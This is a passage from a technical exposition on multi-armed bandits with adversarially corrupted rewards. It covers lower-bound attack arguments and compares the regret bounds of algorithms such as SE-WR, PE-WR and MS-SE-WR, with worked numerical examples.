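In the second problem, the adversary changes the reward from 0.4 to 0 on the first 10,000 pulls of arm 2, which uses at most 4,000 units of corruption. During these pulls the learner observes the same rewards as in the first problem, so it behaves the same way. With probability at least 1/2, it pulls arm 2 at most 10,000 times. In that case it loses 0.2 in each of at least 990,000 rounds, or at least 198,000 in total. The expected regret is therefore at least 99,000, about as much as choosing at random would lose. A learner given C = 4,000 could use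 SE-WR, whose regret bound √(KT) + KC is about 9,400, ignoring constants and logarithms.

In general, a corruption budget of 4R can force an expected regret of at least ΔT/2 − R, which is linear in T whenever R is sublinear. Wang and colleagues state this limit as a theorem and credit it to He and colleagues and to later work by Zuo. Liu and Shroff's attack covered algorithms with clean regret of order log T, while this attack works for any clean regret R.

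Noise does not protect the learner. If the rewards are Gaussian, the adversary can subtract 0.4 from each reward of arm 2, which gives them the same distribution as in the first problem. If the rewards are clicks, the adversary can delete a random share of them, as in the earlier example with the two ads, with the same average corruption per pull.

Some algorithms are even easier to attack. With unbounded rewards, Zuo's attack on UCB needs less total corruption than the regret UCB incurs without corruption, because the false rewards make UCB pull each competing arm only order log log T times. An attack on ε-greedy with a standard exploration schedule needs total corruption of order log T, because ε-greedy keeps trying every arm at random, regardless of past rewards.

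In the example, a weak adversary facing a randomized learner could need up to 400,000 units of corruption, because it would have to lower arm 2's reward in every round.

The adversary needs a smaller budget when there are more arms. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* gives the argument. Among the K − 1 worse arms of the clean problem, at least one gets no more than R/(Δ(K − 1)) pulls on average. The adversary makes that arm the hidden best one, so a budget of about 4R/(K − 1) is enough. For an algorithm with clean regret of order √(KT), this budget is of order √(T/K).

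The argument doesn't contradict SE-WR's guarantee for known C, because assuming a higher corruption level raises both SE-WR's regret when rewards are uncorrupted and the amount of corruption needed to make it eliminate the better arm.

### Which bounds remain possible

Suppose an algorithm has regret of order $T^a+C^b$ for every C, with a between 1/2 and 1. Its clean regret is of order $T^a$, so a budget of that order can force linear regret. At this budget the bound equals $T^a+T^{ab}$, which must be at least of order T. Hence

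$$b\ge\frac1a.$$

For a bound of the form $T^aC^b$, with C at least 1, the same budget gives $T^{a+ab}$, and therefore

$$b\ge\frac1a-1.$$

With a = 1/2, the smallest possible corruption term is C² if it is added and C if it multiplies √T. With a = 2/3, it is $C^{3/2}$ if it is added and √C if it multiplies $T^{2/3}$. Both bounds for MS-SE-WR, KC√T and $\sqrt{KC}\,T^{2/3}$, therefore have the smallest possible exponent of C for their power of T.

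With K arms, a corruption budget of order √(T/K) can force linear regret on any algorithm whose regret without corruption is √(KT), so an added C² term needs a factor of at least order K.

For fixed gaps, BARBAR's regret bound against a weak adversary has the form log² T + C. Wang and colleagues point out that no bound consisting of a power of log T plus a fixed power of C can hold against a strong adversary. If the regret without corruption is of order log² T, a corruption budget of that order can cause linear regret, but the bound would still be only a power of log T.

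### PE-WR

PE-WR, short for phase elimination with wide confidence radius, has regret of order √(KT) + KC² up to logarithmic factors and does not require C as an input. Wang and colleagues build it from SE-WR by dividing the run into phases that double in length. In each phase, the algorithm pulls the remaining arms equally often and applies SE-WR's elimination rule to that phase's average rewards. The assumed corruption level starts at √(T/K) and later halves from one phase to the next.

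The table shows four phases of a million-round run for the arms with means of 0.9 and 0.7, using δ = K/T. The last column assumes that the averages equal their expected values and that the adversary corrupts only that phase.

| Rounds in the phase | Assumed corruption | Lead at which the rule drops an arm | Corruption that removes the better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 512 | 2.37 | impossible |
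| 2,048 | 256 | 0.76 | 980 |
| 4,096 | 128 | 0.31 | 1,040 |
| 8,192 | 64 | 0.16 | 1,480 |

On clean rewards, PE-WR drops the worse arm at the end of the 8,192-round phase and has a regret of about 1,640. SE-WR with its default corruption level of √(T/K), about 700, has a regret of about 2,600. But an adversary can make PE-WR drop the better arm with about 980 units of corruption, whereas SE-WR withstands about 2,250.

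### Why losing the best arm late costs little

The later phases of PE-WR may assume too little corruption and drop the best arm. The proof shows that one of the arms remaining at that point is nearly as good.

Let L be the length of the first phase whose assumed corruption level, Ĉ, is below the true level, C. Every earlier phase assumed a level of at least C, so the best arm has not been eliminated. In this phase the algorithm pulls each remaining arm n times, where n is at least L/K. Let e be the part of the confidence radius that accounts for random noise.

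If the rule drops the best arm, another arm must lead it by more than 2(e + Ĉ/n) in the observed averages. Chance and corruption can account for at most 2(e + C/n) of this lead. The true mean of the other arm is therefore lower than that of the best arm by at most

$$2\Bigl(e+\frac Cn\Bigr)-2\Bigl(e+\frac{\hat C}{n}\Bigr)\le\frac{2C}{n}\le\frac{2KC}{L}.$$

Later phases may drop the best remaining arm again. Each phase is twice as long as the one before, so the possible loss halves each time, and these losses add up to at most 4KC/L per round.

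The rest of the run lasts about CL rounds, because the assumed level takes about log₂ C halvings to fall from C to 1, and the phase length doubles each time. The total loss is therefore of order

$$CL\times\frac{KC}{L}=KC^2.$$

For two arms, a million rounds and C = 100, the first phase whose assumed corruption level is too low has 8,192 rounds and a level of 64. The algorithm pulls each arm 4,096 times in that phase, so an arm that displaces the best one can be worse by at most 2 × (100 − 64)/4,096, or about 0.018. Over the remaining 984,000 rounds, this adds at most about 17,300 to the regret, compared with 20,000 for KC².

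The √(KT) term is regret from learning which arms are good, and it arises even without corruption. After a phase of length L, chance alone can leave arms with gaps of order √(K/L), up to logarithmic factors, still in use. Pulling them throughout the next phase, which lasts 2L rounds, adds regret of order √(KL). The phases double in length, so the last one dominates the sum.

Phased elimination was already known from linear bandits. According to Wang and colleagues, when the bound in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* is applied to K separate arms, it contains a K²C² term, which PE-WR reduces to KC².

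In the simulations with ten arms and 200,000 rounds, PE-WR had lower regret than SE-WR with the default level when nothing was corrupted. It still did well against the attack of Jun and colleagues with a budget of 6,000, but not with 9,000. On a second set of arms, with larger gaps, its regret stayed sublinear at every budget. The theorem can't explain these successes, because KC² exceeds the number of rounds when C is above about 141. A likely reason is that the attack starts using its budget in the first round, while PE-WR can hardly drop an arm during the first 5,000 rounds and starts each phase with new averages.

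### Comparing the rates

To compare the bounds, let $C = T^b$ and treat $K$ as a constant. PE-WR's regret bound is then of order $T^{1/2}$ for $b$ up to $1/4$ and $T^{2b}$ for larger $b$. MS-SE-WR's bound is of order $T^{1/2+b}$ with CORRAL as its master and $T^{2/3+b/2}$ with EXP3.P.

PE-WR has the best of these three rates up to b = 4/9, where 2b equals 2/3 + b/2, and EXP3.P has the best rate above that. CORRAL has a better rate than EXP3.P only below b = 1/3, and PE-WR has a better rate than both in that range. In a run of a million rounds, b = 1/3 corresponds to C = 100 and b = 4/9 to C = 464.

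The table gives the exponents of T at these two crossing points and the value of b at which each bound becomes vacuous, meaning it no longer rules out linear regret. The last two rows are for SE-WR with a fixed assumed corruption level.

| Method | Bound | Exponent at b = 1/3 | Exponent at b = 4/9 | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-WR | √(KT) + KC² | 0.67 | 0.89 | from b = 1/2 |
| MS-SE-WR with CORRAL | KC√T | 0.83 | 0.94 | from b = 1/2 |
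| MS-SE-WR with EXP3.P | √(KC) T^(2/3) | 0.83 | 0.89 | from b = 2/3 |
| SE-WR assuming √(T/K) | √(KT) | 0.50 | 0.50 | above b = 1/2 |
| SE-WR assuming T^(2/3)/K | T^(2/3) | 0.67 | 0.67 | above b = 2/3 |

Of the three adaptive results from Wang and colleagues, only the EXP3.P version has a sublinear bound between b = 1/2 and b = 2/3, and they use this range to argue for studying multiplicative bounds. But SE-WR covers the same range with a smaller regret bound if the operator fixes its level at $T^{2/3}/K$. For two arms and a million rounds, this level is 5,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, SE-WR's bound is then about 11,400 for any C up to 5,000, while the EXP3.P version's bound is 141,000 at C = 100.

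### Fixing an assumed level

He et al. apply the fixed-level approach to linear contextual bandits with d features. When C is unknown, their algorithm assumes a corruption level of √T. Its regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, if the true C is at most √T. If C is larger, the algorithm has no useful guarantee, and their lower bound shows that no algorithm with near-optimal regret in the absence of corruption can have one.

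With K separate arms, this result gives regret of order K√T for corruption up to √T. Wang and colleagues describe their own bound of √(KT) as better by a factor of √K, but it covers corruption only up to √(T/K). If their algorithm, SE-WR, assumes corruption up to √T, its regret is also of order K√T.

They also describe PE-WR's bound as having the same order as SE-WR's with the default level, but it is higher over much of the range. In the example with two arms and a million rounds, the KC² term in PE-WR's bound exceeds √(KT) once C passes about 27, while SE-WR's bound stays at order √(KT) until C reaches about 700. At C = 100, the bounds are about 21,400 for PE-WR and 2,800 for SE-WR, ignoring constants and logarithms.

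The attack argument shows that assuming a fixed corruption level is close to optimal in the worst case. Suppose an operator accepts a worst-case clean regret of order R, which must be at least √(KT). SE-WR with an assumed level of R/K then has regret of order R for every C up to R/K, ignoring logarithmic factors. A strong adversary with a budget above order R/K can force linear regret on any algorithm with that clean regret.

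The operator must therefore decide how much clean regret to accept in return for protection. An algorithm with clean regret of order $T^{0.75}$, for example, might still have sublinear regret when C exceeds √T (He et al.). For two arms and a million rounds, SE-WR achieves this when its corruption level is set to $T^{0.75}/K$, or about 15,800. Its regret bound is then about 33,000 even if no reward is corrupted.

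Adaptive methods can still do better on particular problems. PE-WR did so in the example without corruption, and MS-SE-WR did so in the simulations with the largest budget. The worst-case rates don't reflect these advantages because they depend on the gaps and on how the adversary uses its budget.

### Richer reward models

Two papers from 2026 also rely on an assumed corruption level. One of them, *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, studies rewards whose mean is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of d features, such as the probability of a click. Its guarantee for unknown C relies on an upper bound $\bar C$ that the operator supplies. The paper uses the attack argument to show that its rate for known C can't hold for every C when C is unknown. A high-probability guarantee does not avoid this limit, because one with a small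 enough failure probability implies a guarantee for the expected regret.

A generous $\bar C$ adds a lot to the regret bound in this model. The corruption term is of order $d(1+\kappa)\bar C$, where d is the number of features and κ is large if the reward function is nearly flat somewhere. For click probabilities as low as 1 percent, κ is about 100. Over a million rounds, each ending in a click or no click, setting $\bar C$ = √T = 1,000 adds about 100,000 to the bound per feature. The main term, which depends on the noise, is at most about 500 per feature.

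The factor κ can reflect actual losses. In one example, a poor option rarely earns a reward, and the adversary erases those few rewards for on the order of κC rounds. The zeros barely narrow the algorithm's confidence set, so it keeps choosing the poor option even when given C. It is an open question whether another algorithm could avoid the factor. The paper's simulations don't test unknown corruption, because the algorithm received the true budget.

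Tani and Futami's method for heavy-tailed rewards also needs the user to supply an upper bound on the total corruption, although they state that it requires no prior knowledge of that total. The natural default for the bound is √T.

If the noise has a bounded moment of order 1.5 and there are a million rounds, the clean regret R is of order 10,000d, where d is the number of features, and the assumed corruption level is 1,000. The general attack needs a budget of order R/d, or 10,000. The two results therefore leave open whether an algorithm with this clean regret could tolerate more than 1,000 units of corruption, or whether heavy tails allow an attack with a smaller budget.
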